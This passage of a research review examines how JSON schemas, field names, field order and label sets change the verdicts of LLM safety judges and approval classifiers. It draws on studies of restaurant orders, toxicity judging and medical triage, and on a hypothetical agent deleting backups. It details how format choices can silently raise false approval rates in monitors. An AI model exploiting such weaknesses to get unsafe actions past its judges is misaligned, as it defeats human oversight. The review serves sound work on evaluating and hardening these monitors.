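| How GPT-4o-mini answered | Accuracy | Typical length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 60% | 752 |
| JSON mode, no schema | 51% | 436 |
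| Long schema described in the prompt | 34% | 852 |
| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

The long schema led to longer responses than free text, but nearly half as many correct answers. The extra tokens presumably went into fields such as `difficulty_estimate` and `potential_pitfalls`, which do little to help solve an equation. The forced call failed differently, because the model had no chance to reason before writing the function's inputs, and the replies were less than half as long. When the call was optional, GPT-4o-mini mostly did not call the function and scored 57%.

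The larger GPT-4o scored 56.3% in free text, 17.0% when the prompt allowed only `{"answer": <number>}`, and 58.7% when the JSON also had a reasoning field. The two JSON prompts differ by a few words. For this model, having no room to reason hurt the score far more than the JSON format did.

An approval classifier that returns only `decision` has the same layout as the condition in which GPT-4o performed worst. Unless the model reasons before it answers, it has to decide the backup case in its first few tokens.

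### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

One remedy, often called delayed formatting, is to let the model reason freely and format the result later. Lee and colleagues tested this using two separate calls. Compared with a single structured call, two calls raised accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 combinations and lowered it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points.

Hidden thinking had a similar effect within a single call. It produced significant gains in 43 combinations and losses in 11. When Lee and colleagues turned thinking on for both structured output and free text, most of the disadvantage of structured output disappeared. The thinking was about the same length whichever format the prompt requested, and hardly any of it was about the format, so the model seems to have solved the problem first and then written the JSON. Thinking did not remove the loss on writing tasks, where asking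 for LaTeX made the prose itself worse.

Using a second call to convert the free-text answer often scored higher than free text alone, by 8 points for one model on the science questions. Conversion alone could not raise the score, so the second call must have changed or completed some of the answers, or made them easier to score. That is welcome in a mathematics test but riskier in an approval system. If the first call's answer is that the agent should ask the user before deleting the backups, but the second call can only return "approve" or "block", the second call makes the decision.

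Fan also tested a version with a single call, in which the prompt told the model to solve the problem in plain language and then restate the solution as JSON. Haiku's score rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 37.4% to 56.7%. But this JSON had three top-level fields instead of seven sections. Haiku had already scored 86.0% with another three-field schema without solving the problem in plain language first, so the shorter schema could account for its whole gain. GPT-4o-mini had scored only 47.1% with that schema, so solving the problem in plain language first probably did help it.

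Nguyen and colleagues compared the final step more cleanly. They gave six Qwen models the last-letter puzzle, let each reason freely, and then had it state its answer in either plain text or JSON. With identical reasoning and no mask, JSON answers scored higher for all six models, by 2.7 to 6.6 points. The results varied a good deal between runs, but they show no sign that JSON syntax itself damages an answer the model has already worked out.

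### The study that mostly found no effect

Yuan and colleagues at American Express gave GPT-4o the same questions in free text, JSON, XML and YAML, and separately varied the role it was told to play, such as a teacher, a chef or a detective. They then tested whether the format, the role or both caused changes in its accuracy. Their main finding was that format had no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios.

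That figure counts every comparison twice because Yuan and colleagues judged each one at two thresholds of statistical significance. Eight tasks and three structured formats made 24 comparisons. Format had a significant effect in 2 of them at the usual 5% threshold and in 3 at the looser 10% threshold, including one improvement.

A real effect may not be statistically significant in a small test. On 40 questions about running mobile networks, JSON raised accuracy from 25% to 33%, but that is too few questions to tell whether the change was due to chance. The effect also depends on the model. On Shuffled Objects, JSON lowered the score of GPT-4.1, a later model than GPT-4o, from 98.5% to 85.9%. JSON did not affect OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, on any of the three tasks Yuan and colleagues gave it.

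Still, the study is reasonably consistent with the others. Its schema had only two fields, with the reasoning first, and GPT-4o also had little trouble with a similar schema in Fan's tests.

### From equations to risk judgements

Two of Yuan and colleagues' tasks are the closest to risk judgement in these studies. GPT-4o read 1,782 statements that language models had written about credit applicants, and answered yes-or-no questions about them. One task asked whether a statement matched the applicant's details. GPT-4o got 69.3% right in free text and between 68.9% and 71.3% in the structured formats. The other asked whether a detail, such as a low installment rate, really implied good or bad credit. Accuracy was between 48% and 50% in every format, which is no better than guessing, so this task could hardly show a drop in accuracy from structured output.

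The first credit task and the 2024 classification results suggest that a short schema does little harm when a judgement takes one or two steps. Many approval decisions are this simple, such as whether to allow a command that lists the files in a folder.

Other decisions are more like mathematics. Suppose the agent in the backup case asks to run a script that builds a folder name from three variables and then deletes the folder's contents. The judge has to trace the variables to learn that the folder holds the backups, and a mistake at any step gives the wrong verdict. Fan found a similar contrast within one benchmark of multiple-choice questions. With a schema that asked for an analysis of each option, Haiku 4.5 gained 15 points on law, where comparing the options helps, and lost 13 on physics, where the answer depends on a sequence of calculations. These figures are rough because they come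 from a single run of 100 questions per subject, but they suggest that a schema can help a judge compare an action with a list of rules and hinder the same judge when it has to work out what the action will do.

The effect also depends on the model. Most of the large losses were in small, cheap models without hidden thinking, which a team that checks every action has good reason to use as judges. None of these studies includes the strongest current models, which may well do no worse with JSON on ordinary cases.

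Even a reliable estimate of how much JSON output lowers accuracy on mathematics wouldn't show what a safety team most needs to know, which is whether the extra errors would approve dangerous actions or block harmless ones. Fan's tests mostly counted unfinished replies as errors, whereas an approval system that fails closed would treat them as refusals. In such a system, a long schema with a short token limit could block a lot of harmless work without approving anything dangerous.

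The same format tax can produce different error rates. If a new schema lowered accuracy by 4 points for the classifier that approved 3 of 20 dangerous requests and blocked 8 of 80 harmless ones, it would make four more errors per 100 requests. If all four were harmless requests that it now blocked, the false block rate would rise from 10% to 15%, and users would complain. If all four were dangerous requests that it now approved, the false approval rate would rise from 15% to 35%.

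## Do approvals and risk labels change when only the format changes?

The most direct test keeps the cases the same, changes the format and counts the bad requests that get through. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) did this with restaurant orders.

### Restaurant orders with and without an enforced schema

Li's benchmark, OrderBench, has 300 customer messages and a seven-item menu. For each message, a model returns a JSON object with a status, the items to order, the customer's allergies and dietary constraints, any question for the customer, and reasons. The status can be `accepted`, `needs_clarification` or `rejected_safety`. The model should accept 180 of the orders. The other 120 conflict with a stated allergy or diet, or include something the restaurant doesn't sell.

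Four open models answered every message twice. The first time, the prompt asked for JSON and included the schema as text. The second time, the provider also enforced the schema. Neither run used free text, so the comparison shows the effect of enforcement, not of JSON itself. Li calls it an unsafe acceptance when a model accepts an order that should not go through, and reports these as a share of all 300 cases:

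| Model | Output fits the schema, requested → enforced | Correct status | Unsafe acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% → 100% | 98.0% → 98.7% | 0.3% → 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% → 100% | 78.7% → 78.0% | 15.0% → 14.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7% → 100% | 74.3% → 69.7% | 13.3% → 8.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91.7% → 100% | 60.0% → 61.0% | 45.0% → 41.7% |

Across the four models, the false approval rate on the 120 bad orders was 43% without enforcement and 39% with it. Unsafe acceptances fell significantly for Llama and Gemma, the two smaller models, and did not change significantly for the other two. With enforcement, every object fit the schema, but many decisions were still wrong. Gemma did about as well as a program that accepts everything, which would get 60% of the statuses right.

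One customer wrote, "No dairy for me, add cheese sauce to fries." Qwen, with the schema enforced, accepted the order. A simplified version of such an object might look like this:

```json
{
  "status": "accepted",
  "items": [{"item": "fries", "quantity": 1, "add": ["cheese sauce"]}],
  "constraints": ["no dairy"]
}
```

The schema requires one of three statuses and a whole number for the quantity, and this object has both. Nothing in the schema links "no dairy" to cheese sauce. Li recommends a separate program that checks each order against the menu and the customer's constraints, and blocks the order if it conflicts with either. Such a program would catch this order, but only because the model recorded the constraint. In nearly 5% of Li's cases, the models made a mistake in recording allergies.

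Llama's results are harder to interpret. With enforcement, its unsafe acceptances fell from 40 to 25, but its wrong status choices rose from 77 to 91. It must therefore have made more errors of other kinds, such as refusing or querying a harmless order, or choosing the wrong kind of refusal. Based on Li's totals, there were at least 66 of these with enforcement and at most 53 without.

The 15 unsafe orders that enforcement prevented may not all count as a gain either. Li ran the models at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token, so a mask should not change a reply that already fits the schema. The improvement should then come from the 94 Llama replies that had broken the schema, and a strict system that rejects such replies would have blocked all of them anyway. By this reasoning, the strict system would have let through at most 25 unsafe orders without masking,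 so enforcement would have made it no safer. Enforcement would have helped a more lenient program that read the status and ignored the other defects. This reasoning is only approximate, because the results for GPT-OSS and Qwen also changed slightly, even though all their replies fit the schema with and without enforcement.

### Emotional stories and rule-bound decisions

*The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) compared JSON with free text in 5,760 runs across eight models. The cases are loan applications, grade appeals, and emergency triage, where the model either prioritizes a patient or lets the patient wait. An explicit rule settles each case. For instance, one loan applicant has a credit score of 672 and the rule requires 680, so the model should deny the loan.

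They also tested whether an emotional story can sway such decisions. They added either a moving account of hardship or a neutral passage of similar length, then subtracted the approval rate with the neutral passage from the rate with the emotional one. The difference was −0.8 percentage points in free text and −0.5 in JSON. In a second set of 5,760 runs, it was −0.9 points with a four-field JSON object and −0.1 with a two-field one. In both experiments, the format had almost no effect on how much the story swayed the models.

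Chun and Elkins's format comparison reports the effect of the story, not the error rates, so it doesn't show whether the judge is equally accurate in both formats. Suppose a judge approves 5% of the applicants it should deny when it answers in free text, and 30% when it answers in JSON, whichever story they tell. The comparison would show no difference because the story has no effect in either format, even though JSON makes the judge six times as likely to approve a bad loan.

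Each estimate also has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, so the test could miss a difference of a few points. And the rules leave little room for judgement. In a separate test with three borderline cases, the emotional story had its largest effect on a grade appeal that depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress". It raised approvals by 8.2 points, although this could be chance. Chun and Elkins did not include the borderline cases in their comparison of formats.

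### Harmful content

The closest evidence on content moderation is an old study, *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (Salinas and Morstatter, 2024), which tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and three Llama 2 models on 11 labelling tasks, including judging whether online comments were toxic. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 79.6% of the time when the prompt specified no format, 78.5% when it asked for JSON, and 73.2% in JSON mode.

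Asking for JSON lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points, but specifying a format changed at least 10% of the predictions, or at least 1,100 of the 11,000 answers. If each of these changes turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, roughly 610 answers became wrong and 490 became right, so the changes mostly offset each other in the average. The overall figures mix toxicity with tasks such as grammar and humor, so they don't show whether the model missed more toxic comments.

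Other studies of harmful content test slightly different questions. In *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) found that asking for a numerical score instead of a label lowered the accuracy of all three models they tested on a set of tasks that included toxicity. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) warns that changing the layout of the moderation policy a model reads can change decisions on particular posts while the overall metrics stay the same. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) compares whether models follow four verdict formats, but doesn't compare whether the verdicts are right.

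Changing the format usually changes the wording too, and wording alone can have a large effect. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge how six models had responded to 400 harmful requests. Zhang wrote 12 versions of the judge's prompt, all of which defined harm in the same way and asked for a JSON verdict with a rationale. Depending on the version, the judge labelled between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses as harmful. Even among versions that shared the same structure and role for the judge, the figure varied by up to 20.1 percentage points.

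Most of this disagreement was about copyright, where the share labelled harmful varied by 39.6 points. In every other category, including cybercrime and chemical and biological weapons, it varied by 5.4 points or less. Zhang had no correct labels to compare with, so the results can't show which prompt was best. But a team that rewrites its judge's instructions while moving to JSON could see a large change in its verdicts that JSON didn't cause.

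### Medical triage

Researchers have compared formats more thoroughly in medical triage, where a model decides how urgently a patient needs care. Rating an emergency too low is like a false approval, and sending a patient with a minor complaint to the emergency department is like a false block. The experiments compare free-text answers with a single letter from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). The letter resembles a schema with only a `decision` field, though none of the experiments uses JSON.

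Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant, rated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies too low when it had to answer with a letter. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave that study's 60 reference cases to six other models. They used the cases both in their original wording and rewritten as a patient might put them, and asked for either a letter or free text. Two language models then converted the free-text answers into letters.

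| Wording of the case | Answer | Acceptable ratings, all 60 cases | Emergencies rated too low, 4 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than 6 points, while the share of emergencies rated too low ranged from 17% to 50%. That range comes from only four cases covering two illnesses, but it shows how a format can change a label. One patient had symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and no test results. In free text, the models told the patient to check glucose and ketone levels immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or couldn't be checked. The language models that converted these answers to letters often chose C, a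 visit within 24 to 48 hours. When the models giving the advice had to pick a letter themselves, they chose the more urgent D in all 12 runs.

The free-text advice may not have been a mistake. A doctor who reviewed one of these answers, without seeing the scores, agreed that it amounted to C and considered it appropriate and safe. About 60% of all the free-text answers made emergency care depend on information the model didn't have, and a single letter can't express that condition. In the invented example of the conditional approval, the forced label dropped the condition and allowed the action, but in the ketoacidosis case it produced the more cautious answer.

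The same researchers also found the opposite effect with their own asthma test case, which described an emergency. When the models had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the one for emergency care in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. In free text, all three recommended emergency care every time. Two Claude models gave the right answer in all 25 runs in both formats.

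Small models differ from one another as well. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, tested three of them on a set of 60 such cases in patients' words:

| Model | Accuracy, letter → free text | Rated too low | Rated too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0% → 71.7% | 20 → 5 | 7 → 8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% → 71.7% | 4 → 8 | 7 → 9 |
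| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% → 68.3% | 12 → 8 | 3 → 6 |

The difference for Qwen could be chance. For the smaller Gemma model, most of the drop in accuracy came from how the letters were matched to the options. When the researchers tried every other way of assigning the four letters, its average accuracy rose to 69.8%, close to its free-text score. Having to answer with a letter therefore doesn't explain the drop by itself.

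Their measurements of the models' internal activity fit the idea that the format acts when a model picks its answer, not when it reads the case. However, the experiment's design partly guarantees this result, because the answer instructions came after the case. These models process text from left to right, so the instructions could not affect how a model had already read the case.

### How accuracy can hide a change in the errors

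The clearest example of errors shifting in opposite directions comes from Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AcuityBench*. They tested 12 models on 527 medical cases with a clear right answer. Each model gave a letter in one test and an ordinary conversational reply in the other, and GPT-4.1 then assigned a letter to the reply. The results for three of the models were:

| Model | Accuracy, letter → conversation | Rated too urgent | Not urgent enough |
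|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2% → 77.2% | 14.2% → 4.9% | 8.5% → 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.8% → 78.0% | 25.1% → 8.0% | 4.2% → 14.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% → 71.9% | 7.7% → 2.5% | 7.1% → 25.6% |

All 12 models shifted toward less urgent ratings in conversation. When a model's two answers differed, the conversational one was less urgent 91% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 made 120 errors in each format, but in conversation it overrated the urgency of 49 fewer cases and underrated it in 49 more. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more accurate in conversation, but the share of cases it underrated more than tripled.

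Some of this shift may come from the instructions and the scoring. Only the prompt for the letter, not the conversational one, defined the four levels of urgency. Models also tended to open with mild advice, such as calling a doctor, and list the signs of an emergency further down. GPT-4.1 could score these replies as less urgent. It agreed with one human reader on 75% of the replies that reader rated and with another on 84%, while the two readers agreed with each other on 73%.

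The arithmetic behind flat accuracy is the same for an approval classifier:

> accuracy = 1 − (share of dangerous cases × false approval rate) − (share of harmless cases × false block rate)

A new format may make a judge more likely to approve without making it better or worse at distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones. Suppose the format raises the odds of "approve" over "block" by the same factor in every case. Clear cases keep their verdicts, but some close ones switch from "block" to "approve". Some of those are harmless, so the false block rate falls, and others are dangerous, so the false approval rate rises. If equal numbers are harmless and dangerous, accuracy stays the same.

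The classifier that approved 3 of 20 dangerous requests and blocked 8 of 80 harmless ones made 11 errors, for an accuracy of 89%. If a new format turned five blocks into approvals in each group, the classifier would approve 8 dangerous requests and block 3 harmless ones. Its accuracy would still be 89%, but its false approval rate would rise from 15% to 40%.

The two errors still need to be counted separately when the judge reasons first, even though reasoning first helped so much in mathematics. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that in safety detection, reasoning improves accuracy but can reduce the share of unsafe cases a model catches at critical decision thresholds.

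In live traffic, average accuracy can rise while the model approves more dangerous requests. If only 10 in every 10,000 requests were dangerous, the new format would raise accuracy from 90% to 96% because it would block far fewer harmless requests, but it would approve four of the dangerous ones instead of one or two.

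## Do field names, labels and field order change the answer?

A team that has settled on JSON still has to choose each field's name and description, the order of the fields, and the labels the judge may use. These choices can affect the verdict, just as the wording of the prompt can, because the model usually reads the schema before it answers and writes the field names as part of its answer.

### Instructions inside the schema

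Each field in a JSON schema can carry a description, which is text meant to explain what belongs there. In the backup case, the `risk_level` field might look like this:

```json
"risk_level": {
  "enum": ["low", "medium", "high"],
  "description": "High if the action could destroy data that nobody can restore."
}
```

That description is a rule for judging, so the team could put the same sentence in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model. Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, measured how much the location matters after a classifier kept putting short keyword inputs into a category meant for full questions. Rewriting the definition hadn't helped, but moving the same text from the schema to the system prompt improved the results immediately.

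In Lin's experiment, models sorted 48 short workplace messages by the structure of their argument. For example, "We should cancel the launch. The servers can't handle the load" gives a conclusion and then a reason. The four labels were made-up words (tomil, varek, selmo and drava), so a model could not guess a category from its name. Without definitions, most models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4.1 scored 46%, apparently because it used only two labels and they happened to fit many messages.

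Lin tested ten configurations of six models, some with hidden thinking, and ran every condition five times. In the conflict condition, the system prompt gave the correct definitions, while the schema gave each label another label's definition.

| Model | Definitions in system prompt | Definitions in schema | Right in prompt, wrong in schema | In schema, plus a reasoning field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
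| GPT-4.1 | 89.6% | 77.1% | 86.7% | 97.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.3% | 80.0% | 93.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4, thinking | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 73.3% | – |
| GPT-5.5, thinking | 100% | 100% | 75.8% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.5% | 53.8% | 7.1% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.8% | 82.9% | 65.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, thinking | 83.3% | 81.7% | 63.8% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 93.3% | – |
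| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 98.8% | 97.9% | 94.2% | – |

When the instructions agreed, the location of the definitions mattered only for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 without thinking, which scored 11 to 13 points higher with the definitions in the system prompt. That is a difference of five or six messages, and Lin repeated the same 48 messages, so we can't tell from the repeats whether it would hold for others. When Lin left the definitions in the system prompt but wrote them as a block of JSON, GPT-5.4 fell to 78.8%, slightly below its score with the schema. The JSON notation, rather than the location, could therefore explain the whole loss for GPT-5.4 and about half of it for GPT-4.1, although Lin treats such formatting effects as minor.

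Conflicting definitions had much larger effects. A model that followed the swapped definitions perfectly would score zero, so Haiku's 7%, far below guessing, means it mostly followed the schema over the system prompt. GPT-5.5's result is more worrying because a developer would likely miss the problem in ordinary testing. It got every message right wherever the definitions were placed, but lost 27 points when the schema and system prompt conflicted. Thinking hardly helped. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 largely ignored the wrong definitions.

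A team could create such a conflict by accident. It might change its system prompt to say that deleting any backup is high risk, and forget that the schema still reserves "high" for production systems. Pydantic, a Python library that many developers use to write schemas, also includes the notes that programmers attach to their code, so a note meant for a colleague can reach the judge as an instruction. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) keeps these notes when it reproduces its prompts because Pydantic passes them to the model.

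Real conflicts are usually milder than Lin's, where every definition was wrong. Lin's schema also had a single field, and further experiments with several fields found no reliable effect of placement. Many of the more natural tasks couldn't test placement because the models already understood the categories and scored nearly perfectly wherever the definitions were. A judge probably doesn't need a definition to see that wiping a production database is high risk. Definitions matter more where a team's policy gives its labels unusual meanings.

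### What a field's name does

A field name affects the answer more directly than a description does, because the model writes the name immediately before the value. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, tested the wording of field names on mathematics problems. The schema had a reasoning field and an answer field. Le renamed the reasoning field from `steps` to "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps", and changed nothing else about the structure.

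The name appeared in two places, the copy of the schema in the prompt and the copy that the decoder enforced, and Le varied them separately. These are the results for three of the seven models on the GSM8K school problems:

| Model | `steps` in both | Long name enforced only | Long name in prompt only | Long name in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3% | 89.1% | 84.2% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.1% | 79.4% | 77.6% | 73.1% |
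| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.5% | 48.5% | 63.5% | 68.5% |

Enforcing the long name while the prompt still used `steps` helped five models and hurt two. Llama-3.2-3B lost 12 points this way but gained 8 when the prompt used the long name too. A developer who renames a field would normally change it in both the prompt and the enforced format, and six of the seven models improved by 3 to 14 points when both were changed. A mismatch also lowered accuracy in Nguyen and colleagues' film-review test, where the mask allowed only labels that were not in the prompt.

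The effects of names are hard to predict. Le's main tests always took the most likely token. When Le sampled tokens at random instead, enforcing the long name alone went from helping one model by 6 points to hurting it by 13. On a harder set of problems, most of the differences were too small to separate from chance. Le also tested only small open models and renamed only the reasoning field. A leading name such as `why_this_is_dangerous` would presumably push a judge toward blocking, but results on equations don't measure how much.

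### Reasons before or after the verdict

Lin's biggest improvements came from adding a required reasoning field before the label. With the definitions still in the schema, this raised accuracy by 15 to 24 points in the five configurations that had room to improve, and all five then did better than they had with the definitions in the system prompt. This compares having a reasoning field with having none. A field after the label could not have helped in the same way, because the model would already have written the label.

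Here is the backup case with the decision first:

```json
{
  "decision": "approve",
  "reason": "The user asked for more space, and these are the largest old files.",
  "risk_level": "low"
}
```

When the model writes "approve", it has processed the user's message and the command but has written nothing about them. The sentence that follows continues a text in which the decision is already "approve", so the model tends to produce reasons that fit. With the reason first, the same model might write that there is no sign of another copy, and that sentence would then raise the probability of "block". In symbols, the chance of blocking is:

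> decision first: P(block | request)
>
> reason first: the sum, over every possible reason, of P(reason | request) × P(block | request, reason)

The second line shows that writing the reason first can help or hurt, depending on how often the model finds the reason that matters. Suppose the model blocks the deletion 95% of the time after noting the missing copy and 20% of the time after any other reason. If it notes the missing copy in 70% of runs, it blocks 72.5% of the time overall. If it notes the missing copy in only 20% of runs, it blocks 35% of the time. If the same model would block half the time without giving a reason, writing the reason first improves its judgment in the first case and worsens it in the second.

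Castillo gave GPT-4o a set of reasoning puzzles with the same two JSON fields in either order. It scored 46.7% with the reasoning first and 33.3% with the answer first. In *Order Matters in Hallucination*, Xie (2024) describes a Claude model that could correctly compare 9.11 and 9.9 but said 9.11 was greater when it had to answer before explaining. In a small test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the two orders led to contradictory answers on 7 of 30 questions, though some of those answers might have changed even if the same prompt had been repeated.

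Early work on LLM judges pointed the same way. Jia, Komma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement*, found that models rated conversations more accurately when they analyzed them before giving a label. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), a GPT-4 judge answering in JSON gave 25 sets of dialogues an average score of 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it wrote the score first, although the reasons were similar. The averages alone don't show which order was more accurate, but they fall on either side of a cut-off of 4, so a team using that cut-off would have to reset it after reordering the fields. The gap shrank when the researchers removed a set of special rules from the prompt, which suggests that the effect of order depends on the other instructions.

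Published safety judges share no standard field order. The moderation prompt in *CARO* (2026) asks for an analysis, then the harmful passage, then the classification. *Prefix Probing* (2025) lists its classifier's JSON fields in nearly the opposite order: whether to answer the request, a risk label, a probability, the risk categories and a brief rationale.

### When software sorts the fields

A developer can put the reason first in the schema and still get the decision first. In the forum thread *Gemini does not respect the order of the properties in a schema*, a developer reported that Google's software ignored the field order. The developer wanted `rationale` to come before `choice` so that the reasoning would determine the decision. Another user found that the order seemed alphabetical, which put `choice` first, and a third said this was having a huge effect on results.

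The three fields in the backup case would have had the same problem. In alphabetical order they are `decision`, `reason` and `risk_level`, so the judge would have given its decision before its reason. The program reading the output would not have detected the problem, because it finds fields by name, whatever their order.

The workaround in the thread was to choose field names whose alphabetical order matched the intended order. Renaming `reason` to `analysis` would put it first, though the decision would still come before the risk level. The rename would also change the field's wording, which Le found can matter in itself.

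Google announced on November 5, 2025 that its API, including the OpenAI-compatible version, now returns fields in the order the schema lists them for Gemini 2.5 and later models. A team that tuned a Gemini judge before then may have tuned one that gave its decision before its reason. With Anthropic's models, the decision can still come before the reason if the schema marks the reason as optional.

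### Judges that did better with the score first

Some recent evidence goes against the advice to put reasons first. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) used a 32-billion-parameter model to rate text from 0 to 2 on qualities that included fluency and toxicity. They adapted prompts from earlier work that asked for an explanation and then a score. Asking for the score first improved the model's agreement with people, but they don't report by how much. They also had another motive for the change, since it cut each judgement from about 150 tokens to 10. With the score first, the model did well on toxicity, matching the human rating on 172 of 200 texts and missing by one level on the other 28.

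In *BoRP*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had judges rate 700 real chatbot conversations from 1 to 5 for user satisfaction, then compared the ratings with those of experts. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Reason, then score | Score, then reason | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.245 | 0.564 | 0.565 |
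| Qwen3-14B | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.690 | 0.733 | 0.697 |

All three judges did worst when they gave the reason first. The difference is small enough to be noise for Qwen3-14B but very large for Qwen2.5-14B. Much of that large loss seems to come from using the scale differently rather than from confusing good conversations with bad ones. Correlation, which isn't affected by whether a judge is generally harsh or lenient, fell only from 0.577 to 0.476 when the reason came first. This fits with the shift in average scores in *LLM as a Scorer*. Such a shift would matter to any program that acts on a fixed cut-off.

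Sun and colleagues conclude from the bottom row that stronger models benefit from explicit reasoning. But Qwen3-Max did best when it gave its reason after the score, so the written reason could not have influenced the score. The prompt wording might explain the result, since the score-first prompt told the model to form a rationale and base its score on it, while the score-only prompt did not.

These results may differ from Castillo's because of the details of the task. Sun and colleagues allowed only one concise sentence of reasoning, which is enough to identify a single piece of evidence but not to reason through several steps. Judging satisfaction with a conversation also depends on an overall impression, whereas solving a logic puzzle takes steps. An approval classifier with a one-line `reason` field might resemble either task, depending on whether the danger is obvious from the command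 or the judge has to trace a script's variables to find it.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges generally became less consistent when the prompt told them to give a verdict with no explanation. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) found, however, that models that interpret images produced more parsing errors when they gave the rationale first, though further training largely removed the problem.

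### What hidden thinking changes

If a model thinks before it writes the JSON, even a decision in the first field can draw on that thinking, so the order of the visible fields should matter much less. Lin's results for GPT-5.4 fit this. With the definitions in the schema, the model scored 80% without thinking and 100% with either thinking or a reasoning field.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, turning on medium thinking changed the score by about a point at most when the definitions were correct, while adding a reasoning field raised it from 81.7% to 99.2%. Lin suggests that the schema's structure helps the model apply the definitions. A simpler possibility is that Sonnet did little or no thinking about the two-sentence messages, and the required field made it write out some reasoning. Either way, turning on thinking guarantees less than requiring a reasoning field, because the model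 may not use the setting.

### When the judge cannot say "cannot tell"

A schema also limits the possible verdicts. *ForeSight* (2026) uses a judge that must label a chatbot's reply as safe (0) or harmful (1). It must return only `{"label": 0}` or `{"label": 1}`, without thinking out loud. In borderline cases, it may choose 1 only if the reply materially enables concrete harm. Under a related prompt, a classifier receives only the beginning of a reply and must predict the verdict on the whole. If the text is too short or ambiguous, the classifier should prefer 0 unless the text already clearly signals concrete harm.

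That default may suit a monitor that will see more of the reply later, but an approval classifier with the same default would approve when information is missing. Theologitis and colleagues' fact-checking judges had the opposite default, to answer "no" if unsure. With only two labels, neither design's output shows whether the judge was certain or unsure.

*ReasoningShield* (2025) adds a third label, "Potentially Harmful", to its safe and harmful levels to accommodate ambiguous cases and allow more targeted responses. Measurements of how such a label changes the two error rates are hard to find, but some of the effect can be calculated.

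If the classifier that approved 3 of 20 dangerous requests and blocked 8 of 80 harmless ones could also answer `cannot_tell`, it might use that label for 12 requests: 2 dangerous ones it had approved, 4 harmless ones it had blocked, and 6 harmless ones it had approved.

| What happens to `cannot_tell` | False approval rate | False block rate |
|---|---|---|
| No such label | 15% | 10% |
| A person decides correctly | 5% | 5% |
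| The software blocks the action | 5% | 17.5% |
| The software approves the action | 15% | 5% |

When a person is available, both error rates fall, but there are 12 interruptions per 100 requests. When no one is available, the label mostly reduces one kind of error while increasing the other, though the team can still use it to see which verdicts were doubtful. A real judge might also overuse the label. Or it might rarely use the label on dangerous requests it is wrongly confident are safe, and then the false approval rate would barely change.

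### The order of the options

The order of the options, such as "approve" before "block", should make no difference to the answer. *Maya a1* (Khan and L, 2026) tested this on Laya, a small model that scores a list of options in one pass without writing any text. Laya answered 951 multiple-choice questions with the options in several orders, and its answer to 25.8% of them changed in at least one order. Some of the questions were in languages that Laya handled badly, but the figure was still 19.7% for English alone.

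The model's answers changed mostly when it was unsure. The order affected its answer on 54% of the questions in the third where it was least confident, and on 8% in the third where it was most confident. Combining its answers across all the orders, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy only from 69.1% to 69.7%, so readers could hardly tell from the average that a quarter of the individual answers were unstable.

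Further training on 2,818 examples with the options in random order reduced the share of answers Laya changed to 7.2%. Training on the same examples without shuffling reduced it to 11.4%, so most of the improvement came from the extra training rather than the shuffling. A different design, which gives every option the same position in the model's input, reduced it to 0.5%. Khan and L checked the answers against labels from another language model and kept only questions on which that model gave consistent answers, so the test probably left out many hard cases.

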